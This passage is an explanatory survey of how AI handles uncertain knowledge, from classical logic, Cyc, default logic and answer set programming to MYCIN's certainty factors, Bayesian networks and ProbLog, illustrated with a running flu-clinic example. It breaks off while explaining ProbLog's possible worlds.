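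These figures depend heavily on the rules failing independently. If the same 1% of patients broke every rule, all 100 rules would hold for the other 99%. If no patient broke more than one rule, every patient would break exactly one, so the rules would never all hold. The staff cannot tell from each rule's reliability alone where their clinic lies between these extremes.

The 37% also overstates the damage to conclusions that depend on only a few of the rules. Three rules, for example, all hold about 97% of the time. A false rule about rashes need not affect a conclusion about fever, at least until someone records the exception.

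### How a contradiction spreads

Ben's arrival left the clinic with a knowledge base that entails everything, even that Ann has a broken leg. A short proof, in which ∨ means "or", derives the broken leg step by step:

```
1.  Flu(Ben)                        stored fact
2.  ¬Fever(Ben)                     stored fact
3.  ∀x (Flu(x) → Fever(x))          stored rule
4.  Fever(Ben)                      from 1 and 3
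5.  Fever(Ben) ∨ BrokenLeg(Ann)     from 4
6.  BrokenLeg(Ann)                  from 2 and 5
```

Line 5 follows because "A or B" is true whenever A is. Line 6 follows because if one of two sentences is true and it isn't the first, it must be the second. People use both patterns every day, but together with a contradiction they let you prove any sentence at all, which logicians call explosion. A similar proof shows that Ann's leg is not broken. The simple logic programs described earlier escape explosion only because they cannot express "Ben has no fever".

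The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Non-monotonic Logic* (2001) describes a cautious remedy: accepting only what follows from all of the largest groups of stored sentences that contain no contradiction. Lines 1 to 3 conflict as a trio, but any two of them are consistent, so there are three such groups, each with one line left out. If the staff have also stored "Ann has flu", that sentence belongs to every group and remains a conclusion. The remedy blocks the conclusion that she has a broken leg, which doesn't follow from any of the groups. But the staff can also no longer use their rule in the ordinary way to conclude that she has a fever, because one group omits the rule.

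### The Chevrolet with measles

Builders of expert systems, programs that apply rules gathered from specialists, used "brittle" in another sense. *CYC* (Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd, 1985) calls software brittle when it fails on problems its builders did not foresee. It quotes McCarthy's 1983 complaint that expert systems are hard to extend beyond their original scope and "usually do not recognize their own limitations".

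*Common Sense Reasoning* (Panton, Matuszek and colleagues, 2006) retells two examples. In one, a user of a program for diagnosing skin diseases answered its questions as if a 1969 Chevrolet were the patient. The user reported reddish-brown spots on the body, with no more on the trunk than elsewhere, and the program diagnosed measles. In the other, a program approved a car loan for an applicant who was 18 years old and had worked in the same job for twenty years.

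Both programs lacked facts that nobody had thought to write down: cars do not catch diseases, and nobody has worked for longer than they have lived. If the loan program had contained the second fact, a classical reasoner could have detected that the application contradicted it and raised an alarm. A contradiction can be a useful warning in this way, even though it is disastrous to reason from. These examples are weak evidence against logic, because rules in any other notation would also fail without the missing knowledge.

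Doug Lenat tried to solve the problem of missing facts by storing far more of them. In 1984 he began the Cyc project in Austin, Texas. His team expected to enter at least a million facts by hand, mostly ones that writers leave out, such as that people who die stay dead. The project's language, CycL, extends first-order logic, partly because almost every general statement has exceptions. The rule that dogs have four legs, for example, fails for three-legged dogs.

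Each Cyc sentence therefore carries one of five labels: "monotonically true", "default true", "unknown", "default false" or "monotonically false". A "default true" sentence is one that new information can override, not one that is partly true. The team also gave up on keeping millions of sentences consistent with one another, and instead divided the knowledge base into "microtheories" that only have to be consistent internally. For example, vampires can exist in the microtheory for fiction but not in the one for the real world.

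### The telephone call

An obvious way to handle exceptions is to write them into the rule. The clinic's staff could say that everyone with flu has a fever unless they are frail or have taken paracetamol, which lowers fever.

McCarthy and Hayes (1969), in *Some Philosophical Problems from the Standpoint of Artificial Intelligence*, explained why such lists have no natural end. Their example was a plan to talk to someone by looking up their number in the phone book and dialing it. The plan may fail because the page is missing, the caller is blind, the telephone company misprinted the number, or the system is out of order. Adding a condition to the rule can exclude each of these difficulties, but anyone can think of more, "so it is impractical to exclude each difficulty separately".

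Even a rule that lists every exception can fail when a fact is missing. In *On Reasoning by Default*, Raymond Reiter considers the rule that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches and so on. To conclude that Tweety, a bird, can fly, a classical reasoner must first prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception. If it knows only that Tweety is a bird, it cannot prove this and so cannot conclude that she flies.

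The clinic has the same problem with Carla, a new patient with flu. Nobody has asked whether she has taken paracetamol, so the knowledge base entails neither that she has a fever nor that she doesn't. This result is the same whether one patient in a hundred takes paracetamol before coming in or ninety-nine do, but a nurse deciding whom to examine first would want to know which.

The telephone plan also needed premises about what does not change. McCarthy and Hayes had to add that a person who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. In *On the relevance of logic for AI*, Belle gives the example of painting a box blue and then pushing it. Someone has to state that pushing the box does not change its colour. With n actions and m changeable facts, a knowledge base may need as many as m × n such statements. A clinic with 20 procedures and 50 changeable facts about each patient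 might need 1,000 rules like "taking a temperature does not alter a patient's allergies". AI researchers call this the frame problem.

McCarthy and Hayes suggested adding three operators to logic: "normally", "consistent" and "probably". If a sentence is normally true and consistent with everything stored so far, the system may add that it is probably true. From "if the other person is at home, dialling normally leads to a conversation", the system could conclude that there will probably be a conversation. It would not conclude this if it had also stored that the telephone system was out of order and that nobody can talk over a broken one. Nobody would have to rule out in advance obstacles such as a torn page in the phone book or an inked-out number.

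Their "probably" has no number attached, because they thought the information needed for numerical probabilities was not ordinarily available. They also warned that the ideas were "very tentative and may prove useless", but within about ten years several researchers had worked out full logics along similar lines.

### What nobody has recorded

These logics are nonmonotonic, meaning that new information can remove an earlier conclusion. One of the simplest ways to achieve this is the closed-world assumption, which treats a simple statement as false if the knowledge base does not entail it. In Reiter's example, a traveller who finds no direct Air Canada flight from Vancouver to New York in the airline schedule concludes that there isn't one. The schedule leaves out flights that do not exist because there are far too many to list. Similarly, if 40 of the clinic's 3,000 patients have appointments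 today, the receptionist writes down those 40 names without recording that the other 2,960 patients have no appointment.

Reiter adds that the assumption requires perfect knowledge of the domain. If the people who compiled the schedule did not know whether the airline flew from Vancouver to Chicago, the assumption would imply that it did not. The assumption is safe for the appointment book, which the receptionist keeps complete, but it would be dangerous for a list of allergies, because a patient with no recorded allergy may never have been asked.

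Prolog and similar languages apply the idea during the search for a proof. In a logic program, "not A" holds if every attempt to derive A fails, a rule known as negation as failure. The staff can now write:

```
flu(ann).
flu(ben).
took_paracetamol(ben).
fever(X) ← flu(X), not exception(X).
exception(X) ← took_paracetamol(X).
```

Nothing here makes Ann an exception, so fever(ann) follows. Ben is an exception, so the fever rule does not apply to him. If the staff later add took_paracetamol(ann), fever(ann) no longer follows. They can also add a new kind of exception, such as frailty, as a separate rule, and nobody has to prove that Ann is not frail.

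The program's answer about Ben is still too definite. It cannot derive fever(ben), so it returns "no" when someone asks whether he has a fever, but a patient can take paracetamol and still have a fever.

### One default, step by step

In the default logic that Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed, such questions can stay open. A default has three parts, usually written as

prerequisite : justification / conclusion

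and it permits the conclusion if the prerequisite is known and the justification is consistent with everything else that the reasoner accepts. For the clinic, the default is

Flu(x) : Fever(x) / Fever(x)

If x has flu and nothing contradicts x having a fever, we conclude that x has a fever. Suppose the stored facts are Flu(Ann), Flu(Ben) and ¬Fever(Ben).

1. Begin with the three facts and everything that they entail in classical logic.
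2. For Ann, the prerequisite Flu(Ann) is among the facts, and nothing yields ¬Fever(Ann). Add Fever(Ann).
3. For Ben, the prerequisite is also there, but so is ¬Fever(Ben). The default does not apply.
4. Add whatever the enlarged set entails. No default can add anything more, so stop.

The finished set, called an extension, is consistent and contains Fever(Ann) and ¬Fever(Ben). If a nurse then takes Ann's temperature and stores ¬Fever(Ann), step 2 fails and the new extension no longer contains Fever(Ann). Reiter therefore regards the conclusions of defaults as beliefs that later observations may overturn.

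These steps are circular because step 2 checks the justification against the finished set, which does not exist yet. The official definition avoids this by having the reasoner guess the whole set, then check that the facts and the applicable defaults produce exactly that set. A guess that leaves out Fever(Ann) fails because the default would then apply and add it.

Some sets of defaults have no extension, such as a single default that concludes "not A" whenever nothing contradicts A. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that this cannot happen if every default's conclusion is the same as its justification, as in the clinic's case. Computation poses a harder problem, because a program must establish that no proof of the opposite exists before it can apply a default. Reiter pointed out that in first-order logic there may be no algorithm for this.

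A default also contains no information about how often it is right. If the adults with confirmed flu in the study of respiratory infections mentioned earlier reported their fevers accurately, the clinic's default would have been wrong about roughly four in five of them, unless someone had recorded that they had no fever. The default would be written the same way if it were right 99% of the time. Default logic prevents exceptions from causing contradictions, but the staff cannot learn from it that the exceptions outnumber the normal cases.

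### The Nixon diamond

Defaults can also conflict. In a standard example, called the Nixon diamond after the shape of its diagram, Quakers are normally pacifists, Republicans are normally not, and Richard Nixon was both a Quaker and a Republican. The conclusion from whichever default is applied first blocks the other default, so there are two extensions, one in which Nixon is a pacifist and one in which he is not.

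Logicians distinguish two ways to respond to conflicting extensions. A credulous reasoner accepts whatever appears in at least one extension, which here includes both that Nixon is a pacifist and that he is not. A sceptical reasoner accepts only what appears in all of them, so it draws no conclusion about Nixon's pacifism. Each unrelated conflict doubles the number of extensions, so ten conflicts produce 1,024.

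Some conflicts between defaults can be resolved by preferring the more specific one. Birds normally fly and penguins normally do not, but all penguins are birds, so the default about penguins should take precedence. This does not resolve the Nixon case, because neither Quakers nor Republicans are a subgroup of the other. Designers can instead rank the defaults, for example by the reliability of their sources, but a ranking does not measure how much likelier one conclusion is than another.

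Probabilities would not automatically settle the matter either. Suppose 90% of Quakers are pacifists and 90% of Republicans are not. If few people belong to both groups, these figures are compatible with all Quaker Republicans being pacifists and with none being pacifists. Someone would have to study the people who are both. If 70% of them turned out to be pacifists, a probabilistic system could store and use that figure, but default logic has no way to represent it.

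### The lottery paradox

The staff can't avoid these problems by storing every sufficiently probable sentence as true, because such sentences can together produce a contradiction. The philosopher Henry Kyburg's lottery paradox gives an example. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and exactly one winner, each ticket has a 0.999 probability of losing. If a probability of 0.99 is enough for a sentence to count as true, the staff store "ticket 1 loses", "ticket 2 loses" and so on up to ticket 1,000. Together these sentences entail that no ticket wins. The knowledge base also contains the fact that one ticket wins, so it contradicts itself and, under classical logic, entails every sentence.

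The same problem arises under a stricter threshold if the lottery is larger. With 100,000 tickets, each ticket has a 0.99999 probability of losing. The clinic's 100 rules have the same weakness in a milder form.

McCarthy and Hayes's "probably" leads to the same problem. Under one of their rules, a conclusion is probably true if it follows from premises that are each probably true. Applied to the lottery, this rule implies that probably no ticket wins, and then that a contradiction is probably true. McCarthy and Hayes expected such contradictions and suggested that finding one should prompt a search for its source. In the lottery, however, the search would find no faulty information, because every ticket is very likely to lose. The fault is in the rule, which does not account for how small risks add up.

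Default logic avoids the contradiction, but it doesn't represent how likely each ticket is to lose. Suppose each ticket has a default rule that lets us assume it loses if that is consistent with everything else. These rules give 1,000 extensions, each with a different winner. A sceptical reasoner has no opinion about ticket 7, although its chance of winning is only one in a thousand. A credulous reasoner accepts both that ticket 7 loses and that it wins. Most people would say that it will almost certainly lose, and to reason safely from that they need to keep track of the probability.

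### Answer set programming

Nonmonotonic logic works best where it is useful to have several incompatible sets of conclusions. The main current example is answer set programming, a form of logic programming whose basic version is a fragment of default logic. According to Delgrande and colleagues, its theoretical basis dates from the late 1980s. About ten years later, researchers began to treat its programs as descriptions of search problems. Each acceptable set of conclusions, called an answer set or stable model, is a solution to the problem.

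Suppose the clinic has two rooms and must keep Ann and Ben apart:

```
patient(ann).
patient(ben).
room1(X) ← patient(X), not room2(X).
room2(X) ← patient(X), not room1(X).
← room1(ann), room1(ben).
← room2(ann), room2(ben).
```

The last two lines have no conclusion. They are constraints, which exclude any answer set in which their conditions all hold.

To test a proposed plan, such as Ann in room 1 and Ben in room 2, we first delete every rule with a "not" condition that the plan contradicts. This removes the rules that would put Ann in room 2 and Ben in room 1. We then delete the remaining "not" conditions, which leaves "Ann is in room 1 if she is a patient" and "Ben is in room 2 if he is a patient". From the facts and these simplified rules, we derive exactly the proposed plan. The plan also breaks neither constraint, so it is an answer set. The only other answer set swaps the two patients.

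The two room rules have the same form as Reiter's example of a defective theory, in which A follows if B is unprovable and B follows if A is unprovable. He considered it unacceptable for the conclusions to depend on which rule came first. In answer set programming, the same pattern expresses a free choice. This suits the receptionist, who can use either room plan, but it is a problem in the Nixon example because Nixon either was a pacifist or was not.

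Delgrande and colleagues credit much of the method's success to excellent software, such as the solver clingo, and mention applications to train scheduling, course scheduling and robotics. Such problems often have exact constraints, and a planner who needs a timetable that satisfies them may have little use for probabilities. But Delgrande and colleagues say that researchers arguably still do not know how to fully represent and reason with simple commonsense defaults such as "birds normally fly". They also describe growing interest in counting a program's answer sets instead of finding just one, partly because the counts could support probabilistic reasoning.

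## Why did AI first resist probability, and what changed?

Safe reasoning about the lottery requires a system that keeps track of probabilities. McCarthy and Hayes had considered such systems in 1969. They accepted that a logic for AI would eventually have to allow statements about the probabilities of events, but they objected to attaching a probability to every sentence, for two reasons.

One reason was that nobody knew how to assign probabilities to sentences with quantifiers in a way that matched how strongly people believed them. Suppose each flu patient has a 0.99 chance of a fever, independently of the others. A nurse would rely on the rule "everyone with flu has a fever". But the probability that the rule holds for all of 500 flu patients is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, which is less than 1%, and a single patient like Ben, who has flu without a fever, reduces it to 0.

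The other reason was that people do not usually have the numbers. A joint distribution, which describes all the probabilities in a domain, assigns a probability to every possible world. Two yes-or-no variables, such as flu and fever, make four worlds but need only three numbers, because the four probabilities must add up to 1. Thirty such variables need 2³⁰ − 1, or 1,073,741,823. An expert who supplied one number every second, day and night, would take 34 years. Records would not help much, since a clinic with 3,000 patients has seen at most 3,000 of the combinations.

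Early builders of medical programs made two assumptions to reduce the number of probabilities they needed, as David Heckerman describes in *The Certainty-Factor Model*. They assumed that a patient had exactly one of the listed illnesses, and that the symptoms were independent of one another once the illness was known. A program that checks only for flu, using 29 symptoms, then needs 59 probabilities: one for flu, and two for each symptom, with flu and without. Researchers called this method "idiot Bayes" because the assumptions were often false. For example, a cough and a sore throat tend to occur together among patients without flu, because a cold causes both.

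### MYCIN's certainty factors

In the mid-1970s, Edward Shortliffe and Bruce Buchanan looked for a way around these assumptions while working at Stanford on MYCIN, an expert system for diagnosing and treating meningitis and blood infections. According to *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*, a chapter by members of the project, the specialists who supplied the rules used phrases such as "lends credence to". The team first planned to represent these with probabilities, but later chose its own measure, the certainty factor.

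A certainty factor is a number from −1 to 1 that an expert attaches to a rule. It measures how much the evidence in the rule should raise or lower belief in the conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, their combined factor is

x + y − xy.

In Heckerman's example, Mr. Holmes gets a phone call from his neighbour Watson, who says Holmes's burglar alarm is ringing. Watson is a practical joker, so his call supports "the alarm is ringing" with a factor of only 0.5. A second neighbour, Mrs. Gibbons, is more reliable, and her call has a factor of 0.9. The combined factor is 0.5 + 0.9 − (0.5 × 0.9) = 0.95. Watson's call removes half the doubt, and Mrs. Gibbons's removes nine-tenths of what is left.

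MYCIN multiplied the factors along a chain of rules. If a ringing alarm supports "there is a burglary" with a factor of 0.99, the two calls support it with a factor of 0.99 × 0.95, or about 0.94. Each rule needed only one number, and the team could add rules without revising the old ones.

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive certainty factor as the share of the remaining doubt that the evidence removes, and a negative one as the share of the existing belief that it removes. Heckerman's *Probabilistic Interpretation for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985) showed that, under this definition, the final probability can depend on the order of the evidence. Suppose a hypothesis starts with a probability of 0.4, and one piece of evidence has a factor of 0.7 and another has a factor of −0.5. If the favourable evidence comes first, the probability rises to 0.82 and then falls to 0.41.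 In the other order, it falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76.

Heckerman then found a different definition of certainty factors that makes x + y − xy exactly right. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. A positive certainty factor is 1 minus the reciprocal of this ratio, so Watson's 0.5 corresponds to a ratio of 2 and Mrs. Gibbons's 0.9 to a ratio of 10. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising probabilities, each piece of evidence multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by its likelihood ratio. The two calls multiply the odds by 20, so the combined certainty factor is 1 − 1/20, or 0.95, which is also what x + y − xy gives.

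But multiplying the ratios is correct only if the two pieces of evidence are independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false. Suppose a nurse copies one thermometer reading into three sets of notes, and each note supports flu with a factor of 0.5. MYCIN's rule combines these into a factor of 0.875, although the three notes contain no more information than one. Heckerman's example is the Chernobyl disaster, where radio, television and newspaper reports of thousands of deaths might all have come from one telephone interview.

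The assumption is even harder to satisfy when there are more than two possible diagnoses. Symptoms that are independent given each illness will usually not be independent given "not flu", because "not flu" covers several illnesses. Certainty factors depend on stronger assumptions than idiot Bayes, whose unreasonable assumptions they were supposed to avoid.

A further problem affects any scheme that treats uncertain rules like logical ones. Heckerman and Horvitz (1988), in *The Myth of Modularity in Rule-Based Systems*, argue that uncertain rules are easy to write as separate units but can rarely be interpreted separately. Suppose Holmes learns that an earthquake, which can also set off the alarm, has just struck. The alarm is now more likely to be ringing, so the rule from alarm to burglary increases belief in a burglary. That belief should decrease, because the earthquake explains the alarm.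 This problem never arises in classical logic, where A and "if A, then B" yield B however one learned A and whatever else one knows.

MYCIN nevertheless performed well. In 1979, Bill Clancey and Greg Cooper tested how much its exact numbers mattered by rounding the certainty factors and rerunning ten meningitis cases. When they allowed only the values 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1 (and coarse negative values), the program's list of suspected organisms changed in three cases, but its recommended treatment stayed the same in all ten. With only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list changed in nine cases and the treatment in three. According to the project's chapter, MYCIN's chains of rules were short and a single rule often settled a conclusion, so the program rarely had to combine many factors. One drug can also treat many organisms. Other applications may lack these advantages.

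Doyle (1983), in *Methodological Simplicity in Expert System Construction*, saw such results as a reason to abandon the numbers. Experts readily suggested rules but hesitated to attach figures to them, and small changes to the figures made no difference to most systems. Doyle thought that a factor such as 0.3 usually stood for exceptions the expert had not yet spelled out. He proposed storing the rule as a default and adding the exceptions as test cases revealed them. This works for paracetamol, but nobody can list every reason why so many adults with flu report no fever. Doyle conceded that some probabilities are measured and may be hard to break down into cases.

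### Cheeseman's defence

By the mid-1980s, AI had many competing methods for handling uncertainty. Cheeseman (1985), in *In Defense of Probability*, argued that they were all unnecessary and that "probability is all that is needed". This claim also put him in dispute with Zadeh about fuzziness.

Cheeseman thought much of the resistance came from the idea that a probability must be a frequency. On that view, it makes little sense to ask how probable it is that Ben's cousin has flu, because he either has it or does not. Cheeseman instead treated probability as a measure of belief. The staff can then estimate the probability that the cousin has flu from his cough, the season and Ben's diagnosis, even if they have no records of similar cases. This partly answers McCarthy and Hayes's complaint that the numbers are not available. However, it does not reduce how many numbers are needed, and an expert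 cannot supply a billion of them, whether by judgement or by measurement.

Cheeseman also claimed that default logic and many other extensions of logic make more sense as probabilistic reasoning. The lottery example supports his claim, because a probability of 0.999 expresses what default logic could not express about each ticket. The scheduling problems of answer set programming don't support it.

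The computer scientist Joseph Halpern replied to Cheeseman in *Let Many Flowers Bloom*. He attributed two main claims to Cheeseman: that probabilities are the best way to represent all the information about a situation, and that one should always use Bayes' rule to update them with new information. Halpern considered probability the best method then available, and agreed that one could understand certainty factors and several other rivals in terms of it. But he did not think this made probability the right choice for every application, or for every part of one. He added that people could use probability without accepting Cheeseman's Bayesian position, which leaves open where the probabilities come from and how to compute with them.

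### Bayesian networks

Bayesian networks reduced the resources that probabilistic reasoning required. Judea Pearl developed them for AI and presented them in a 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*. Others had found versions of the idea before, and the earliest on Heckerman's list is Sewall Wright in 1921. A Bayesian network is a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it directly. The arrows never form a loop. A variable's parents are the variables with arrows into it, and each variable has a table of its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values.

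Heckerman's network for Mr. Holmes has six variables. Burglary and earthquake are the parents of alarm, alarm is the parent of each neighbour's call, and earthquake is the parent of a radio newscast about an earthquake. No arrow runs from burglary to Watson's call, because a burglary makes Watson call only by setting off the alarm. Once Holmes knows whether the alarm rang, learning whether there was a burglary would not change the probability of the call.

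To find the probability of a possible world, we multiply the probabilities of each variable's value given its parents' values in that world. Holmes's network needs 12 numbers, compared with 63 for a full joint distribution over the same six variables. The 12 are one each for burglary and earthquake, four for the alarm, and two each for the newscast and the two calls.

The saving grows quickly with the number of variables. If each of 30 variables has at most three direct causes, or parents, each table has at most 2³ = 8 rows, and the network needs at most 240 numbers instead of 1,073,741,823. The saving also depends on how many parents each variable has. A symptom with 20 parents would need 1,048,576 numbers by itself, unless the staff found a simpler rule for its table.

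The network also handles the earthquake correctly. Before any calls, Heckerman gives a burglary a probability of 1 in 10,000. The two calls raise it to about 16 in 10,000. When Holmes hears about the earthquake on the radio, the probability that the alarm rang rises from 17% to 73%, and the probability of a burglary drops to about 6 in 10,000. This result follows from the tables, so nobody has to write a special rule connecting earthquakes and burglaries.

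These figures also show that a certainty factor is easy to misread. The calls gave burglary a certainty factor of 0.94 but raised its probability to only 0.16%. Both figures reflect the same increase in the odds, about 16-fold, and the probability remains tiny because burglaries are so rare.

Networks require fewer numbers, and those numbers are easier to obtain. MYCIN's rules ran from symptom to disease, but Heckerman notes that doctors prefer to estimate the probability of a symptom given a disease. That probability is also more stable. For example, the chance that a patient with a fever has flu changes with the season much more than the chance that a patient with flu has a fever. A network can store the more stable probability and calculate the other when needed.

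### Probabilities inside logic

Another group of researchers kept the sentences of classical logic and gave them probabilities. Nilsson (1986) defined a probabilistic logic in which the value of a sentence is the probability that it is true. This value is the sum of the probabilities of the possible worlds where the sentence is true. If the stored sentences do not determine a single value for a conclusion, they may still limit it to a range.

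For example, suppose that "Ann has flu" has probability 0.9 and "if Ann has flu, then Ann has a fever" has probability 0.8. The conditional is false only in the world where she has flu without a fever, so that world must have probability 0.2. The two worlds where she has flu have a total probability of 0.9, so the one where she also has a fever has probability 0.7. The remaining 0.1 belongs to the two worlds without flu, but the given probabilities don't determine how it is divided between them.

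| Possible world | Probability |
|---|---|
| Flu and fever | 0.7 |
| Flu, no fever | 0.2 |
| Fever, no flu | between 0 and 0.1 |
| Neither | the rest of the 0.1 |

The probability that Ann has a fever is the sum of the first and third rows, so it lies between 0.7 and 0.8. Russell reports in *Unifying Logic and Probability* that Nilsson also suggested choosing a single distribution, the one with maximum entropy. This is roughly the most evenly spread distribution that fits the stored probabilities. Here it divides the 0.1 equally, so the probability of a fever is 0.75.

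The 0.8 is the probability of an if-then sentence, which is true whenever Ann does not have flu. The probability that she has a fever given that she has flu is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. The two figures are close only because she probably has flu. For a patient whose probability of flu is 0.05, the if-then sentence has a probability of at least 0.95, even if flu never causes a fever. A clinic that wants to record how often flu patients have fevers should therefore store the conditional probability.

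Nilsson's approach does not solve McCarthy and Hayes's difficulty with quantifiers. If "everyone with flu has a fever" has probability 0.8, there is an 80% chance that there are no exceptions, which is different from 80% of flu patients having a fever. Bacchus (1988), in *Probability Distributions over Possible Worlds*, pointed out that statistical claims of the second kind are hard to express by attaching probabilities to sentences.

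Halpern and Bacchus developed first-order logics whose sentences can state probabilities. Halpern's *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability* distinguishes two kinds of statement. "A randomly chosen bird flies with probability greater than 0.9" is about the proportion of birds that fly, so it needs probabilities over the individuals in a world. "Tweety flies with probability greater than 0.9" is about how strongly someone believes that Tweety flies, so it needs probabilities over possible worlds. Halpern showed how to combine the two in one logic.

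This distinction largely resolves the quantifier problem. The nurse who relies on the fever rule is confident that the next flu patient will have a fever, because 99% of flu patients do, but can still accept that the rule has exceptions. A logic with both kinds of probability can represent the 99% as a proportion, the nurse's expectation about Ann as a degree of belief, and the universal sentence as almost certainly false.

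The extra expressive power makes automatic reasoning much harder. First-order logic is already undecidable, which means no program can determine for every sentence whether it is valid (true in every possible world). But it is complete, so an unlimited search for a proof will eventually find one for any valid sentence. Halpern proved that, in general, no system of axioms and rules can derive all the valid sentences of the logics of probability, so even an unlimited search can fail.

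*Decidability and expressiveness for first-order logics of probability* (Halpern and Abadi, 1994) shows that when the probabilities are over individuals, a program can decide whether a formula is valid if the language has only one-place predicates, such as "has flu", and no way to say that two individuals are identical. Adding a single two-place predicate, such as "infected", makes the problem highly undecidable. The proofs relied heavily on polynomials, but *On the complexity of first-order logics of probability* (Speranski and Grefenshtein, 2026) proves that small parts of these logics remain just as hard without addition or multiplication of probabilities.

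### When one number hides ignorance

One objection to probability is that a single number doesn't show how precisely the probability is known. Saffiotti, in *An AI view of the treatment of uncertainty*, compares the statements that a probability is about 60%, between 40% and 80%, and exactly 60%. A system that stores one number for each proposition records all three as 0.6. Bayesians usually answer that the probability itself can be treated as an unknown quantity with its own distribution, which is narrow if the evidence is good and wide if it is not. This works, but people who may have had trouble supplying one number must then supply more.

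Dubois and Prade (1994), in *Non-standard theories of uncertainty in knowledge representation and reasoning*, set out three requirements for reasoning with rules that have exceptions:

1. The system must distinguish facts about the present case from general knowledge.
2. It must represent partial ignorance without bias.
3. It must be able to withdraw conclusions when it receives new facts.

They argue that classical logic meets only the second, because its general rules do not allow exceptions and new facts cannot overturn its conclusions. Bayesian networks meet the first and third. Their probability tables contain the general knowledge, and facts about a patient set the values of particular variables. A fever can be probable given flu but improbable given flu and paracetamol, so a new fact can reverse a conclusion without changing the tables.

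To show that Bayesian networks fail the second requirement, Dubois and Prade consider a knowledge base that leaves three worlds possible. Suppose the staff know only that a patient has exactly one of flu, a cold or Covid. In classical logic, "flu" and "flu or a cold" are both undecided. But a probability distribution can give them the same value only if it assigns probability 0 to a cold, which would rule out a cold. If the staff divide the probability equally, "flu" gets 1/3 and "flu or a cold" gets 2/3.

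A Bayesian can reasonably reply that "flu or a cold" should get a higher probability than "flu", even though both are undecided, because it is true in every case where "flu" is true and in others too. Dubois and Prade's related point, that an equal division of probability depends on how someone describes the possibilities, is harder to answer. If the staff list colds from two viruses separately, there are four possibilities and the probability of flu falls to 1/4, although they have learned nothing new about the patient.

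One solution is to use a set of probability distributions. The staff might know only that the probability of flu is between 0.1 and 0.4. If a test result is ten times as likely with flu as without it, they can apply Bayes' theorem to every distribution in the set and get a new range of about 0.53 to 0.87. The width of the range represents how little they knew at the start. Nilsson's logic similarly gave a range of 0.7 to 0.8 for the probability of Ann's fever.

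However, if the staff know nothing at the start and allow every probability between 0 and 1, the same test leaves the range unchanged. A starting probability close enough to 0 stays near 0 even after its odds increase tenfold. To learn from the test, the staff must first exclude some starting probabilities, which requires the kind of information they were trying to do without. When two patients' ranges overlap, the system also cannot determine which of them is more likely to have flu.

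Dubois and Prade favour possibility theory, which gives each world a degree of possibility from 0 to 1, with at least one world at 1. The possibility of a sentence is the highest degree among the worlds where it is true. Its necessity, a measure of certainty, is 1 minus the possibility of its negation. If flu, a cold and Covid all have possibility 1, then "flu" and "flu or a cold" both have possibility 1 and necessity 0. Dividing colds into two kinds would not change these values.

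The theory also extends classical logic by arranging sentences in layers of certainty. The staff could put their observations in the top layer and the fever rule in a lower one. When Ben's case contradicts the rule, the system can keep the observations and set aside the lower layer, so it does not conclude that Ann has a broken leg.

But possibility theory doesn't handle the lottery well. All the tickets have the same chance, so every world must have the same degree of possibility, and since at least one world has degree 1, they all do. "Ticket 7 loses" then has necessity 0. The theory is no more informative here than the sceptical default reasoner, because it takes the highest degree and ignores how many worlds there are. This makes it insensitive to how someone divides up the possibilities, but the number of tickets is what matters in a lottery.

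### Rules about objects and relations

Dubois and Prade acknowledged that Bayesian networks "make certainty factor-based expert systems obsolete". But these networks lack the ability to state a general rule once, which attracted McCarthy to first-order logic. A Bayesian network has a fixed list of variables, so in this respect it resembles propositional logic. Russell illustrates the difference between the two logics with the rules of chess, which take about one page in first-order logic and about 100,000 pages in propositional logic.

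If the clinic's network has 30 variables for each of 3,000 patients, it has 90,000 in total. The probability tables for Ann and Ben may be identical, but the network has no general rule that the same probabilities apply to every patient. When a new patient registers, someone has to add another 30 variables. At first, researchers wrote ordinary programs with loops to build these repeated parts.

Copying does not help with connections between patients. Flu spreads within households, so Ann's probability of infection depends on whether the people she lives with have it. The arrows between patients therefore differ between households and change when somebody moves. In first-order logic, the staff could write one rule about any two patients who live together and store the addresses separately.

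Researchers began to design languages that combine such rules with the probabilities of a Bayesian network. Russell lists several early ones, including David Poole's Independent Choice Logic and Taisuke Sato's PRISM, and ProbLog came later. In these languages, a rule with variables can apply to every patient, and the system can work out the dependencies among particular patients from the stored facts. Most of them are still limited in what they can express. In *Statistical relational learning and neuro-symbolic AI*, Belle (2023) considers someone who is certain that Alice or Carol smokes but has no probability for either. Many distributions fit that belief, and most of these languages either forbid such a statement or add assumptions that select one distribution.

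## How does probabilistic logic programming work?

Most languages that combine logical rules with probabilities use the distribution semantics, which Taisuke Sato published in 1995. It puts all the uncertainty into basic facts, each of which is true with a stated probability, independently of the others. Ordinary rules then determine which other statements are true.

Others had come close to this definition before. Dantsin described very similar programs in 1991, but apparently nobody implemented them. In 1993 David Poole proposed probabilistic Horn abduction, in which a system looks for assumptions that would explain an observation, such as an illness that would cause a fever, and calculates their probabilities. Both Poole's system and PRISM, the language Sato later developed, required the explanations of an observation to be mutually exclusive, which is awkward in medical diagnosis because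 a patient can have two illnesses at once.

ProbLog, an extension of Prolog, has no such restriction. De Raedt, Kimmig and Toivonen introduced it in *ProbLog* (2007), along with a solver they tested on networks of genes and other biological concepts.

### One program and its sixteen worlds

The clinic's staff could write this ProbLog program about a single patient:

```
0.1::flu.
0.05::infection.
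0.9::flu_causes_fever.
0.7::infection_causes_fever.
fever ← flu, flu_causes_fever.
fever ← infection, infection_causes_fever.
```

The number before each basic fact is its probability, and "infection" means any infection other than flu. The fact flu_causes_fever is true if flu would give this patient a fever, whether or not the patient has flu. The numbers are illustrative, and the study of respiratory infections mentioned earlier suggests a figure far below 0.9 for adults.

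The semantics has three steps:

1. Choose independently whether each basic fact is true.
2. Run the ordinary logic program on the facts that came out true. The result is one possible world.
3. To find the probability of a statement, add up the probabilities of the worlds where it is true.

A world's probability is the product of p for each basic fact that is true in it and 1 − p for each that is false. Four facts make 2⁴ = 16 worlds, and the patient has a fever in seven of them.

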